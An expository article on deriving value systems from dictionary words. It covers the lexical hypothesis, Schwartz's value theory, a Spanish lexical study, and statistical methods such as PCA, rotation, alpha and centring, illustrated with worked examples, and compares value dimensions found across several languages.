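# Deriving value systems from the words people and language models use

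## What is the lexical hypothesis, and why apply it to values?

In psychology, a value is something a person treats as important and as a guide to choice across situations, such as honesty, wealth, family or freedom. Some values are compatible and others compete. A value system is a set of values together with these relations of similarity and opposition. Researchers build value systems in two main ways. A theorist can reason out which values human beings need and then write a questionnaire to measure them. In the psycholexical approach, researchers collect the words that name values from a dictionary, ask people to rate how much each one guides their lives, and look for dimensions, which are groups of words whose ratings rise and fall together. Psychologists developed this method to study personality and applied it to values in the early 2000s. Since 2024, researchers have tried versions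 of it on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, using words that the models produce.

The approach is meant to produce a list of values that no theorist chose. The psychologists Saucier and Goldberg (1996) argued for using it in personality research in *The Language of Personality*. They observed that investigators keep confirming their preferred models with their preferred sets of questions, and are then puzzled when colleagues who use other questions remain unconvinced. Anyone can write an unlimited number of questionnaire sentences, so nobody can show that a particular selection is fair. But a language has a limited number of single words for describing people, so a researcher can go through them all.

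### The hypothesis and its history

This approach only works if the dictionary has words for what matters. The lexical hypothesis is the assumption that it does, because speakers of a language come to encode the differences that matter to them in its words. In 1981, Lewis Goldberg gave the version that psychologists usually cite, which is that the more important a difference between individuals is in their dealings with one another, "the more languages will have a term for it". His earlier paper, *Language and Personality*, explains the mechanism: people notice an important difference, want to talk about it, and eventually invent a word for it.

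Saucier and Goldberg distinguish the claim that important attributes get words at all from the claim that more important attributes are better represented. The second claim has Goldberg's version across languages and a version within a single language, where a more important attribute should have more synonyms and finer shades of meaning. The statistics depend heavily on this second claim. If a language has twenty loosely synonymous words for kindness, respondents will rate them alike, the ratings will correlate, and a kindness dimension will appear. Saucier and Goldberg concede that a single isolated adjective proves very little in a vocabulary as large as that of English.

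The idea predates the name "lexical hypothesis". In 1884 Francis Galton searched a dictionary for words that describe character and estimated that there were about a thousand. Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert made a more thorough search in 1936, taking 17,953 terms from an unabridged Webster's dictionary and sorting them into four columns. One column held 4,504 terms for stable traits, such as "aggressive" and "sociable". The others held temporary states ("frantic"), evaluations ("worthy"), and a mix of talents, physical qualities and other terms. Raymond Cattell then started from the trait column but cut it to 171 terms, largely because he lacked the resources to collect and analyse more data.

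*The Structure of Phenotypic Personality Traits* (Goldberg, 1993) describes what followed as a series of failed attempts to find a number of dimensions other than five. Cattell believed that his data contained at least a dozen, but others who analysed his variables could replicate only five. John Digman, who had argued for ten, found clerical errors in two of Cattell's correlation tables. When he reanalysed various older datasets, the dimensions matched across them only if he extracted no more than five. Warren Norman suspected that Cattell's small selection of variables explained the result, so he assembled a far larger pool of 18,125 words, about 2,800 of which described stable traits. Goldberg tested Norman's conjecture with larger sets of adjectives and found the same five dimensions: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability, and intellect (or openness to experience).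 These dimensions, known as the Big Five, became the template for some of the most widely used personality questionnaires.

Sceptics who set out to replace the Big Five ended up finding it again, which is good evidence for it, at least in English. Saucier and Goldberg (2001), in *Lexical Studies of Indigenous Personality Factors*, reviewed work in English and twelve other languages and found that the Big Five reappeared better in some than in others. Italian and Hungarian studies gave a different set of five, and Hebrew and Philippine studies pointed to seven. According to *Intimations of a New Paradigm for Lexical Studies in Psychology*, five dimensions account for only about a quarter of the variance in lexical data. For English, *The Content, Structure, and History of English Trait Words* (2025) reports a different structure of four dimensions (fitness, agency, communion and traditionalism)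 that cover 96% of 2,847 trait words, against 79% for earlier models such as the Big Five. However, its raters judged the words, while people in the Big Five studies described themselves and others, so the studies address somewhat different questions.

### Why values are a harder case than traits

A trait is what someone tends to do, and a value is what someone considers important. The philosopher William Alston showed in 1975 that traits imply matching behavior in a way that needs do not. It is self-contradictory to call a man very cooperative and add that he rarely complies with reasonable requests, but he can have a strong need for close relationships and rarely do anything to foster them. Values are like needs in this respect, because people can prize qualities they lack and be indifferent to qualities they have in abundance.

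Success with traits therefore doesn't guarantee success with values. Another reason for caution is that trait words are typically adjectives, while value words are mostly nouns, such as "freedom" or "loyalty", which name the thing prized. Saucier and Goldberg argue that adjectives suit traits because an adjective picks out a property that distinguishes two members of the same kind and comes in degrees (bold, bolder, boldest). This difference is probably the least serious difficulty, since some languages have no adjectives for human dispositions and often use abstract nouns instead.

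Desirability is more troublesome. Trait words describe both good and bad qualities, such as "kind" and "cruel" or "reliable" and "negligent", and this contrast is so strong that researchers find it when they extract just one dimension. Lists of value words contain few negative ones. When Chen and Ye (2025) compiled a dictionary of Chinese value words in *From Affect to Values*, they excluded the translations of "catastrophic" and "violence" on the ground that values are desirable goals. Respondents can rate everything on such a list as important. They then differ mostly in how they prioritize the values, which is harder to see in the ratings.

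Goldberg's mechanism depends on people's need to describe each other. It helps to know, and to tell others, that a neighbour is hot-tempered. People use words like "equality" and "wisdom" to justify a decision, praise a life or tell children how to behave, but seldom to describe each other. A community may well coin words for whatever it argues about most, but that is a new argument, which the trait research did not test. It also leaves open the possibility that a value with many words for it is one that people preach more than they follow. Researchers also couldn't simply look for values in the trait lists, since the Dutch and German teams had excluded many terms for attitudes and worldviews. They needed a separate list for values, and the first lexical study of values, in Estonian, appeared in 2002.

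### Schwartz's theory

By then the field's dominant value system was one derived from theory. Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, set out in 1992 to identify a comprehensive set of values that people in all societies recognise. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) restate the reasoning in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*. People have biological needs, they have to coordinate with one another, and their groups have to survive. Values are the goals people use to cope with these requirements, and each of Schwartz's ten values addresses at least one of them.

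| Higher-order group | Value | What it aims at |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Independent thought and action |
| | Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge |
| | Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Success by social standards |
| | Power | Status, and control over people and resources |
| Conservation | Security | Safety and stability of self, relationships and society |
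| | Conformity | Restraint of acts that would upset others or break norms |
| | Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | Welfare of the people one is close to |
| | Universalism | Tolerance and protection of all people and of nature |

The grouping here follows Chen and Ye; other summaries leave hedonism out of the four groups. Schwartz arranges the values in a circle, so universalism, at the bottom of the table, is next to self-direction, at the top. The theory's main claim is that neighbouring values have compatible goals, while values far apart on the circle have conflicting ones. Someone who seeks novelty can usually pursue independence in the same act, but pursuing power over others gets in the way of concern for everyone's welfare. Openness to change is therefore opposite conservation, and self-enhancement is opposite self-transcendence.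 Schwartz also holds that conservation and self-enhancement, which make up one half of the circle, serve to control anxiety, while openness to change and self-transcendence express growth.

The boundaries between the ten values are a convenience. Schwartz compared the circle to the continuum of colours, and in 1992 he called his own partitioning of it "arbitrary". In 2012 he and his colleagues divided it more finely, into 19 values. They looked for values whose definitions contained two ideas and checked them against maps of earlier questionnaire data from 83 countries, in which items that respondents rate similarly lie close together. They split security into personal and societal security. An earlier study of Italy, Spain and Germany had already found a difference between the two. Concern for the stability of society strongly predicted the belief that immigration does harm, while concern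 for one's own safety did not. They kept achievement whole because the maps showed no sign of two parts. Answers to a new questionnaire from 6,059 people in ten countries supported the 19 distinctions and largely supported their predicted order.

So data can correct the theory, but the data are ratings of items that the theorists wrote, 56 or 57 of them in Schwartz's original survey. The ratings can't reveal a value that nobody thought to include, and lexical researchers criticize the system for this.

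Cross-cultural psychologists distinguish emic studies, which use categories from a culture's own language, from etic studies, which bring in outside categories to compare cultures. Chen and Ye's dictionary is etic, even though they describe their method as "a lexical approach". They started from 1,068 English words already sorted under Schwartz's ten values, had GPT-4 and a human translator put them into Chinese, and used the result to count value words in people's writing. Such counts can show that a writer cares more about tradition than about power, but they cannot reveal a value outside Schwartz's ten. A psycholexical study begins emically, with the native vocabulary. But two such studies use different words and different respondents, which makes their dimensions hard to compare. For this reason, most lexical researchers follow up with an etic measure, as Saucier and Goldberg note.

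### Do everyday words record what moves people?

Critics object that dictionaries record lay concepts. Ordinary speakers are novices in psychology, and their vocabulary reflects what they notice and like to discuss, which may be a poor guide to what drives their behaviour. Critics often add that physics would have got nowhere if physicists had confined themselves to everyday words. *Observer Bias* (2014) makes a narrower objection, arguing that the lexical approach analyses relations between descriptions of behaviour, not behaviour itself, so it may suit social and verbal phenomena but not biologically based temperament. Uher (2013), in *Personality psychology*, criticised the hypothesis as part of a broader case for a "paradigm shift", arguing that lexical approaches reveal only half of the story.

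Saucier and Goldberg accept much of this. They say that everyday words describe the observable surface of personality but do not explain its causes. In their view, a science of personality needs lay concepts just as a science of physical differences needs height, weight and age, but these are not sufficient in either case. They reject the comparison with physics because people, unlike atoms, talk to each other, and people's judgements of themselves and others are part of what psychologists want to explain.

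This reply is stronger for values than for traits in one respect, because what people treat as important depends partly on the concepts they have, so the words ordinary people use are part of what is being studied. It is weaker in another, because a value is by definition a guide to choice. A method that describes surface characteristics but not their causes can establish that people say family guides them, but other evidence is needed to establish whether it does.

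Researchers can also check the hypothesis's claims, but they were surprisingly late to do so. In *What Types of Terms Do People Use When Describing an Individual's Personality?* (2014), Leising, Scharloth and colleagues asked German participants to describe people they knew. They collected 624 adjectives from these descriptions and had other people rate the importance of each. Terms rated more important appeared more often, both in the descriptions and in nearly 500 million words of online text. But the frequent terms were also more abstract and applied to more people, and a word that fits more people will be used more often regardless of its importance.

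Dustin Wood, in *Testing the lexical hypothesis* (2015), tested three versions of the hypothesis on 498 common English trait words. Joshua Wood, Gurven and Goldberg (2020) summarise the results in *Ubiquitous Personality-Trait Concepts in 13 Diverse and Isolated Languages*. Words that American participants rated as important had no more synonyms than others, and people did not use them more often. But they did correlate more highly with other words, and they were more likely to correlate strongly with one of the dimensions (a high loading). The results are mixed, but they support the part of the hypothesis the method needs most, because the method derives dimensions from correlations. The number of synonyms, which gives the hypothesis much of its intuitive appeal, looks like a poor measure of importance.

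Joshua Wood and his colleagues also matched dictionary entries from 13 small-scale societies to 100 clusters of English trait words. They found nine concepts in all 13 languages and another six in at least 12, so some concepts evidently recur in societies with little contact. But the study did not separately measure how important each concept was to the speakers, and the dictionaries varied widely in size. The one for Afar, in north-east Africa, had 3,455 entries for human attributes, while the older of the two for Kuna, in Panama and Colombia, had 306. All these tests concern traits, so the evidence that languages have more words for important values is, so far, indirect.

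### Kinds of language model

When the respondent is a language model, its answers depend on its training. A language model is a neural network that calculates which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next in a text. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing, and a model with only this training is called pretrained. Given a question, a pretrained model may answer it or may continue with more questions, as an exam paper would. An instruction-tuned model has had further training on examples of requests paired with suitable responses, which makes it answer more reliably. An aligned model has also been trained on judgements by people or other models about which responses are better, usually so that it will be helpful and avoid causing harm. Most public chatbots run on models that have had all three kinds of training.

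## How is a value system built from a dictionary?

A psycholexical study begins by cutting a dictionary down to a value lexicon, the list of value words that people will rate. Morales-Vives, De Raad and Vigil-Colet's study of values in Spain is a good example because it describes this and the later steps in detail. They had to make decisions at every step, and some of these affected which values could turn up at the end, even though the researchers did not start from a theory of values.

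### From 31,428 words to 566

The team began with a database of 31,428 common Spanish words and cut it down in five rounds.

| Who judged | Rule | Words left |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher | Remove words unrelated to human behaviour or thought, such as physical objects | 9,762 |
| The same researcher | Remove words that clearly do not describe values, such as those with a negative connotation | 2,356 |
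| Three judges: that researcher, a professor and a PhD student | Answer yes or no to whether the word describes a value; remove it if all three say no | 952 |
| Eight judges: two professors, three lecturers and three PhD students | Rate from 1 to 5 whether the word describes a value; remove it if the total is below 24 out of 40 | 650 |
| Two judges | Where both consider two words synonyms, remove one | 566 |

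The choice of database matters because the database excludes rare words and words of more than 12 letters. The reason given for the length limit is that most people do not understand or use such long words, which is doubtful for Spanish. *Responsabilidad* (responsibility) has 15 letters and *independencia* (independence) has 13, and both are everyday words. A shorter related word such as *responsable* (responsible) could still get onto the list, but *independiente* (independent) is also too long.

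A single researcher then made the first two cuts, which account for 94% of all the deletions. The researcher tried not to be too restrictive, but the other judges never saw the words removed in these cuts. The second cut also removed negative words, so someone whose guiding value is revenge would probably find no word for it on the list. Chen and Ye later removed negative words in Chinese too.

In the third round, the judges used a definition of values as "what people find important". They preferred nouns unless another form was more natural, so they would choose "communication" over "communicator". This round was lenient, because one yes was enough to keep a word. The fourth round's cut-off of 24 was also lenient, because it amounts to an average rating of 3, which meant "neither agree nor disagree". The average word scored 27.1, so a cut-off three points higher would have removed roughly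 half the list.

Agreement between the judges, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was .71 in the third round and .81 in the fourth. All the judges were academics or doctoral students, so these respectable figures show only that people in a university share an idea of what counts as a value. Other Spanish speakers may have a different one.

Removing synonyms makes it less likely that a dimension will appear merely because Spanish has many words for the same thing, but it also discards some of the evidence about importance that the dictionary was supposed to provide.

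### Collecting the ratings

The researchers asked 532 Spanish undergraduates to rate each of the 566 words on a five-point scale for how important it was to them, meaning how far it guided them. The students were 22 on average, 419 were women, and nearly half studied psychology. They rated the words and completed a 100-item personality questionnaire in a single class session of about an hour, which left five to six seconds per item. At that pace, a student can report a first reaction to a word but has little time to weigh it against the others.

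The choice of respondents affects the structure because the analysis depends on how people's ratings differ. If nearly all the students give friendship a 5, friendship is unlikely to correlate strongly with any other value, however much they care about it. A group that disagreed about friendship might produce a dimension that the students did not. Morales-Vives and her colleagues named the narrow sample as the main limitation of their study.

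A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two sets of ratings go together. It is positive if the people who give honesty higher ratings also tend to give helpfulness higher ratings, negative if they tend to give it lower ones, and near zero if there is neither tendency. Two words can correlate perfectly even if everyone rates one of them two points above the other, because the level of the ratings doesn't affect the correlation. A list of 566 words has 159,895 pairs, far too many to inspect, so researchers need a way to condense the correlations.

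### Principal components analysis with four words

Four words are enough to show how the condensing works. Suppose a large group of people rate honesty, helpfulness, ambition and success, and the ratings correlate like this:

| | Honesty | Helpfulness | Ambition | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 1 | .6 | .2 | .2 |
| Helpfulness | .6 | 1 | .2 | .2 |
| Ambition | .2 | .2 | 1 | .6 |
| Success | .2 | .2 | .6 | 1 |

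Principal components analysis (PCA) replaces the ratings with a few weighted sums that keep as much of the variance, or spread, as possible. The analyst first rescales the ratings so that each word has a variance of 1, which makes the total variance equal to the number of words, here 4. The first component is the weighted sum of the four ratings with the largest variance, given that the squares of the weights must add up to 1. Its variance is called its eigenvalue. Each later component is the weighted sum with the largest variance among those uncorrelated with all the earlier components, until there are as many components as words.

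In this example, the first component gives every word a weight of ½. Its variance is the sum of the sixteen numbers in the table divided by 4, so its eigenvalue is 8 / 4 = 2.0. The second component gives honesty and helpfulness a weight of ½ and ambition and success a weight of −½. The correlations across the pairs now count negatively, so the eigenvalue is (6.4 − 1.6) / 4 = 1.2. The third component contrasts honesty with helpfulness, and the fourth contrasts ambition with success. Each has an eigenvalue of .4, and the four eigenvalues add up to 4, as they should.

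A loading is the correlation between a word and a component, and it equals the word's weight on the component multiplied by the square root of the component's eigenvalue. All four words load .71 on the first component, which accounts for half of the total variance. A person who rates every word high scores high on this component, so it is a general endorsement dimension. On the second component, honesty and helpfulness load .55, while ambition and success load −.55.

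Real value ratings have a general endorsement dimension too. In the Spanish data, the first component accounted for 17% of the variance, which the researchers took as a sign of a general value dimension, as earlier lexical studies had. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, examined six sets of answers to Schwartz's questionnaires. People's scores on the first component correlated between .978 and .995 with their plain average ratings.

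### How many dimensions, and which way round?

The analyst now has to decide how many components to keep. In the example this is easy, because the eigenvalues drop from 1.2 to .4 after the second component. Analysts usually use a scree plot, which graphs the eigenvalues from largest to smallest, and look for the point where the steep slope flattens out. Another popular rule is to keep every component with an eigenvalue above 1, which means it accounts for more variance than a single word does, but this tends to keep too many.

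In the Spanish study, the first three eigenvalues were 96.1, 38.9 and 16.9. From there they shrank gradually to 6.3 for the tenth, with no clear break. The researchers judged that anything from five to ten dimensions was defensible. Comparing the eigenvalues with chance doesn't narrow that range. If 532 people had rated 566 words at random, the largest eigenvalue would have been about 4.1, which is smaller than even the tenth.

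The researchers therefore computed every solution from two dimensions to ten. They rejected those with more than seven because some of the dimensions made no sense to them and did not resemble anything in previous studies. This is a reasonable way to choose, but if researchers prefer solutions that resemble earlier ones, agreement between studies is weaker evidence than if each team had chosen without consulting earlier results. The seven dimensions they kept account for 34.5% of the variance, so the value system leaves out about two-thirds of the differences in the students' ratings.

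As a check, the researchers split the data at random into two parts, repeated the analysis in each, and compared the loadings using a congruence coefficient. The coefficient is 1 when two dimensions have the same pattern of loadings, and .85 is often the minimum for calling them similar. Four of the seven dimensions reached that minimum, with values from .85 to .95, and the other three had .74, .70 and .67. The six-dimension solution did worse, with one dimension at .48. So the study supports about four of its dimensions well and the rest only moderately.

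After choosing the number of components, the analyst usually rotates the solution. The two components in the example can be drawn as the axes of a graph, with each word as a point. Honesty and helpfulness are both at (.71, .55), while ambition and success are at (.71, −.55). Rotation turns the axes without moving the points. After a turn of 45 degrees, one axis passes close to honesty and helpfulness, which now load .89 on it and .11 on the other. Ambition and success have the reverse pattern. The two components together still account for 80% of the variance, but each now accounts for 40%.

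The Spanish team used varimax, a common rotation that turns the axes until the loadings are as close as possible to either high or zero, while keeping the dimensions uncorrelated. This makes the result easier to read, but the rotated and unrotated solutions fit the correlations equally well, so we can't tell from the data which is right. The unrotated solution describes people by how much they endorse everything and whether they favour decency or getting ahead. The rotated one describes them by how much they value each. The general tendency to endorse everything remains after rotation in the small loadings of .11, which let two uncorrelated dimensions account for a correlation of .2 between honesty and ambition.

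Someone then has to name the dimensions. The Spanish researchers looked at words with loadings above .30, where a word at the threshold shares only 9% of its variance with the dimension. One group contained "relaxation" and "temperance" along with "reason" and "good sense". They admitted that these were "somewhat distinct" sets and called the group equilibrium. Another team might have called it wisdom, and readers would then have compared it with different values in other languages.

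A name can also suggest an explanation that the analysis doesn't provide. Budaev (2010) notes in a guide to the method that researchers tend to think variables loading on the same component have a common cause. The table above doesn't show why honesty and helpfulness go together. People may learn both from the same upbringing, or they may rate the two words similarly because both sound moral.

### Cronbach's alpha

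To give people scores on a dimension, researchers usually add up or average the ratings of its words. They then report Cronbach's alpha, which estimates how consistently the words measure whatever they have in common. For a scale of *k* words the formula is

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\text{sum of the variances of the words}}{\text{variance of the total score}}\right)$$

If the words are unrelated, the variance of the total is the sum of the separate variances, and alpha is 0. The more they correlate, the larger the variance of the total and the closer alpha is to 1. For honesty and helpfulness, the separate variances add up to 2 and the variance of the total is 2 + 2 × .6 = 3.2, so alpha is 2 × (1 − 2/3.2) = .75.

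A scale of all four words has an alpha of .67, which is not much lower, even though the words form two groups. A decent alpha therefore doesn't show that a scale measures one thing. Alpha also rises with the number of words. The personality questionnaire that the Spanish students filled in has alphas between .83 and .89, but it has 20 items for each trait, so an average correlation of .2 to .3 between items is enough to produce them. Schwartz (2021), in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, reports an average alpha of only .57 for the values in his 21-item questionnaire. Most of those values have just two items, so the items must correlate at about .4 on average, which is more than the personality items do.

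The same arithmetic applies to judges. If the agreement figures in the Spanish study describe the pooled verdict of each panel, as such figures usually do, then .71 for three judges means that any two of them correlated at about .45, and .81 for eight judges means that any two correlated at about .35. The larger panel's verdict was more dependable because it had more judges, even though they agreed less with each other.

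### Centring

Some people use the top of any rating scale and others stay near the middle. To remove this difference, many value researchers centre the ratings by subtracting each respondent's average from all of that respondent's ratings. Suppose one student rates the four words 5, 5, 4 and 4, and another rates them 3, 3, 2 and 2. After centring, both have the scores +.5, +.5, −.5 and −.5, so the analysis treats them as having the same values. Centred scores are called "ipsative", a term that Jackson and Alwin (1980), in *Factor Analysis of Ipsative Measures*, trace to Cattell in 1944.

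In the worked example, centring removes the first component completely, because that component is the average rating in all but scale. Every number in the table of correlations falls by .5, the variance of the average rating. The variance of each word goes from 1 to .5. The shared variance within a pair goes from .6 to .1, and across pairs it goes from .2 to −.3. Dividing by the new variance turns these back into correlations:

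| | Before centring | After centring |
|---|---|---|
| Within a pair (honesty and helpfulness) | .6 | .2 |
| Across pairs (honesty and ambition) | .2 | −.6 |
| Eigenvalues | 2.0, 1.2, .4, .4 | 2.4, .8, .8, 0 |

A new PCA gives one large dimension, with honesty and helpfulness at one end (.77) and ambition and success at the other (−.77). A researcher who started from this result would report a conflict between decency and getting ahead, while one who used the original ratings would report that the two go together slightly. Both descriptions are accurate, and both come from the same underlying ratings. People who care more than others about honesty also care a little more about ambition, but people who rank honesty high among their own values rank ambition low.

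The Spanish study contains both kinds of analysis. The first used the original ratings and produced seven dimensions, with benevolence and social recognition separate. To compare their results with Schwartz's circle, the researchers then subtracted each student's average from that student's ratings, divided by the spread of the student's ratings, and kept only two dimensions. In this second analysis, justice and solidarity appear at one end of an axis and popularity and success at the other.

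#### When centring is justified

Schwartz defends centring in a chapter that the European Social Survey (2023) publishes with its values questionnaire. He argues that trade-offs between values influence behaviour, so researchers should measure how important each value is relative to a person's other values. This is a good argument if the question is which values people will give up for others. He prefers to leave the ratings as they are and control for each person's average in later analyses, with centring as an alternative. He advises against also dividing by the spread of each person's ratings, as the Spanish team did, because this magnifies errors in individual answers and removes real differences in how sharply people distinguish between their values.

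The other justification is that the averages reflect only how people use the scale. Abdi (2022) describes examiners who agree on which work is best and which is worst but differ in how generously they mark. Subtracting each examiner's average then loses nothing. Borg and Bardi cite a similar example from personality research. Among people with little formal education, the Big Five appeared clearly in the ratings only after researchers corrected for each person's average.

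With values, it is harder to tell whether someone who gives high ratings holds the values strongly or just rates everything highly. Borg and Bardi suggest that people with a high average may be more guided by values in general. In survey data from 54,673 adults in 29 European countries, they found that people with higher average ratings were more likely to report a sense of direction in life (a correlation of .22) and to feel positive about themselves (.24). This fits their suggestion, but people who choose the favourable end of every scale would produce the same correlations. Rudnev (2020), in *Caveats of Non-Ipsatization of Basic Values*, reviewed several explanations for the general dimension, including response style, social desirability and overall motivation, and concluded that none had been shown to explain it fully.

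Rudnev also simulated data in which the true values were known. Centring tended to increase the error when the values really were positively correlated. Leaving the ratings uncentred caused error when the general dimension was large compared with the specific values, or when the values really did conflict. Often, though, the researcher is trying to find out whether values conflict. Rudnev advises researchers to have an explicit theory of what the general dimension is in a given study before deciding whether to remove it.

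More direct evidence could come from asking people to choose between values. Bilsky, Gollan and colleagues point out in *On the relative importance of personal values* that the instruments used to test Schwartz's theory had people rate each value independently, and that researchers then calculated relative importance by centring the ratings.

#### What centring distorts

Each person's centred scores add up to zero, so if one goes up, others must go down. This creates negative correlations even where there is no conflict. If people's ratings of four values were unrelated, centring would make every pair correlate at −.33. With ten values the figure is −.11, and with 566 words it is practically zero. The four-word example therefore exaggerates the problem. In a very long list with the same two groups and the same original correlations, centring would change the correlation between the groups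 from .2 to about −.33 instead of −.6. Some apparent conflict would remain because most of the change comes from removing the general dimension.

A person's centred scores also depend on what else is on the list. Someone who rates honesty and helpfulness at 5 and ambition and success at 3 has an average of 4, so ambition gets a score of −1. If the researchers add kindness and generosity, and the person gives both a 5, the average rises to 4.33 and ambition drops to −1.33. In a lexical study, the list's makeup, and therefore every centred score, depends on how many words the language happens to have for each value and how many of them the judges kept.

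Centring also changes how values correlate with other variables, and sometimes reverses the sign. In the European data, the correlation between valuing security and reporting a sense of direction in life went from .07 to −.08 after centring, while the correlation between tradition and religiousness barely changed, from .33 to .30. In a review of 60 studies that Borg and Bardi discuss, valuing power correlated with agreeableness at −.25 in studies that used raw ratings and at −.57 in studies that used centred ones. Anyone comparing two value systems needs to know whether both teams centred their data.

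Researchers can avoid part of this problem with multidimensional scaling, the method behind Schwartz's maps of values. The usual version uses only the order of the correlations. In the four-word example, honesty is closer to helpfulness than to ambition both before and after centring, so the map is the same. Borg and Bardi accordingly found Schwartz's circle in both raw and centred ratings, though the centred ones came closer to a perfect circle. Borg, Dobewall and Aavik (2016), in *Personal values and their structure under universal and lexical approaches*, found the circle even in ratings of value words from the Estonian lexicon, where earlier analyses had produced a set of dimensions. But in Schwartz's theory, distance on the map is a sign of conflict, and two values can be far apart on it even when their ratings are positively correlated.

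## What structures have been found in human languages, and do they agree?

Lexical studies of values have produced between four and eight dimensions, depending on the language and the researchers' choices. Aavik and Allik published a study of Estonian in 2002, and Renner published one of Austrian German in 2003. *The structure of values among Northern Sotho speaking people in South Africa* (Renner, Peltzer and Phaswana, 2003) took the method outside Europe, and *The Arabic Language and Contemporary Egyptian National Values* (Renner and Myambo, 2007) applied it to Arabic. De Raad and Van Oudenhoven studied Dutch in 2008, and the Spanish team largely followed their procedure.

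| Language | Words rated | Respondents | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonian | 78, cut from 560 | 294 | Benevolence, self-enhancement, broadmindedness, hedonism, conservatism, self-realization |
| German (Austria) | 383 nouns and 299 adjectives | 456 | Balance, intellectualism, conservatism, salvation, profit |
| Northern Sotho | 138 nouns | Speakers in South Africa | Five, mostly reflecting religious and collective values |
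| Arabic (Egypt) | 327 nouns | 773 students | Nobility and compassion, discipline, advancement, self-actualization, belief and commitment, counter-culture |
| Dutch | 641 | 634 | Eight, including benevolence, love and happiness, competence, organization and achievement, status and comfort, family and tradition, and spirituality |
| Spanish | 566 | 532 students | Social recognition, competence, love and happiness, benevolence, equilibrium, family, idealism |

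Each team decided how many dimensions to keep, so the number is less informative than it looks. With five, Morales-Vives and her colleagues would have reported social recognition, competence, love and happiness, benevolence, and family. A sixth dimension combined idealism with equilibrium, and it split in two when they extracted a seventh. If they had stopped at five, the Spanish results would have looked more different from the Dutch results, which have eight dimensions, even though the students' ratings would have been the same.

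The length of the word list also affects which dimensions can appear. Aavik and Allik cut their 560 Estonian words to 78 before their respondents rated them. A theme with only one or two words among the 78 could hardly form its own dimension, however important it was to Estonians. Aavik and Allik also found that their six dimensions all loaded on a single higher dimension, so people who rated one group of words highly tended to rate the others highly too. This higher dimension resembles the general endorsement dimension in the Spanish ratings.

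Renner used a list of nouns for terminal values and a list of adjectives for instrumental values, following a distinction the psychologist Milton Rokeach made in 1973. Terminal values are states people want to reach, such as freedom, and instrumental values are ways of behaving, such as being honest. The nouns gave the five dimensions in the table, and the adjectives gave four similar ones, with conservatism missing. Renner concluded that people do not separate ends from means the way Rokeach did. The same 456 people rated both lists, so some of the similarity may come from their rating habits. Still, the result suggests that the choice between nouns and adjectives matters little in German, except perhaps for conservatism.

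Northern Sotho has no adjectives of the kind Renner had used, so the study of that language used only nouns. Renner and colleagues found that religious themes and social commitment played a larger part than in German. Some dimensions partly resembled the German ones, but they mainly reflected the religious and collective values of traditional African culture.

For the Arabic study, four Egyptian raters took the nouns from a dictionary. Renner and Myambo collected the ratings at one university, then asked a focus group of seven of its current or former students to name and interpret the dimensions. This is a sensible precaution against outsiders reading their own concepts into the results, though seven people from one university can't represent Egypt. The six dimensions accounted for 29.4% of the variance, compared with 34.5% for the seven Spanish dimensions.

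### Which dimensions recur?

Researchers named a dimension benevolence in Estonian, Dutch and Spanish, and the Arabic dimension of nobility and compassion sounds similar. A dimension concerned with wealth, status or success appears at least as often, as self-enhancement in Estonian, profit in Austrian German, status and comfort in Dutch, and social recognition in Spanish. But researchers chose these names, and two dimensions with the same name may contain different words.

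Morales-Vives and her colleagues therefore compared the contents of the dimensions. A translator put the words that mark each Estonian, Dutch and Austrian dimension into Spanish, and the team looked for them among its own 566 words. They found 116 of the Dutch markers, 43 of the Estonian and 47 of the Austrian. This let them score each Spanish student on both the foreign and the Spanish dimensions and correlate the scores.

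Spanish benevolence correlated highly with Dutch and Estonian benevolence. Among the foreign lexical dimensions, Spanish social recognition correlated most highly with Dutch status and comfort, Estonian self-enhancement and Austrian profit. Love and happiness matched the Dutch dimension of the same name, and family matched Dutch family and tradition. Spanish competence was broader than Dutch competence and also covered much of Dutch organization and achievement. Most Spanish dimensions correlated with several dimensions in each foreign system, so the team concluded that the systems do not correspond one to one.

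The team also tested how well all seven Spanish dimensions together predicted each dimension of the Austrian, Dutch and Estonian lexical systems and of Schwartz's system. The multiple correlations, which are correlations between a score and the best weighted sum of its predictors, ranged from .76 to .95, so the Spanish dimensions accounted for 58% to 90% of the variance in the others. Prediction was weaker in the opposite direction for some dimensions. All three lexical systems predicted equilibrium only moderately. The same was true of family in the Estonian and Austrian systems, and of idealism in the Austrian and Dutch systems.

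These figures probably overstate the agreement. The scores on both sides come from the same students' ratings, often of the same words, and the researchers acknowledged that this might raise the correlations. The test shows that the Spanish dimensions cover much of what Estonian or Austrian researchers included in theirs, but because all the respondents were Spanish, it can't show that Estonians' or Austrians' ratings would group the words the same way.

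Religion is an example of how the same values can appear in several languages but be grouped differently. The Dutch and Austrian systems have separate dimensions for spirituality and salvation. In Spanish, words for religion and spirituality load on benevolence, together with generosity, compassion, politeness and decency. The Northern Sotho study also found that religious concerns go together with social ones.

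Other dimensions have no clear counterpart in other languages. Broadmindedness appeared only in Estonian and counter-culture only in Arabic. The Spanish idealism dimension combined ecology, altruism, rebelliousness and political activism with nationalism. The researchers attributed this to Spain's strong regional identities. They may be right, but they proposed the explanation after seeing the result, and idealism was the least stable of their seven dimensions. It would be better to replicate the dimension in Spain before attributing it to Spanish culture.

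The Spanish results were closest to the Dutch ones. This may be because Spain's values are more similar to the Netherlands' than to, say, Austria's, or because the Spanish and Dutch studies used similar methods. The Spanish researchers noted that the Dutch study had used much the same method as theirs, while the Estonian and Austrian studies had differed markedly. De Raad worked on both the Dutch and Spanish studies, and the Spanish team also considered resemblance to earlier findings when choosing how many dimensions to keep. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to use one procedure in all the languages, or several procedures in one language.

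#### Links with personality

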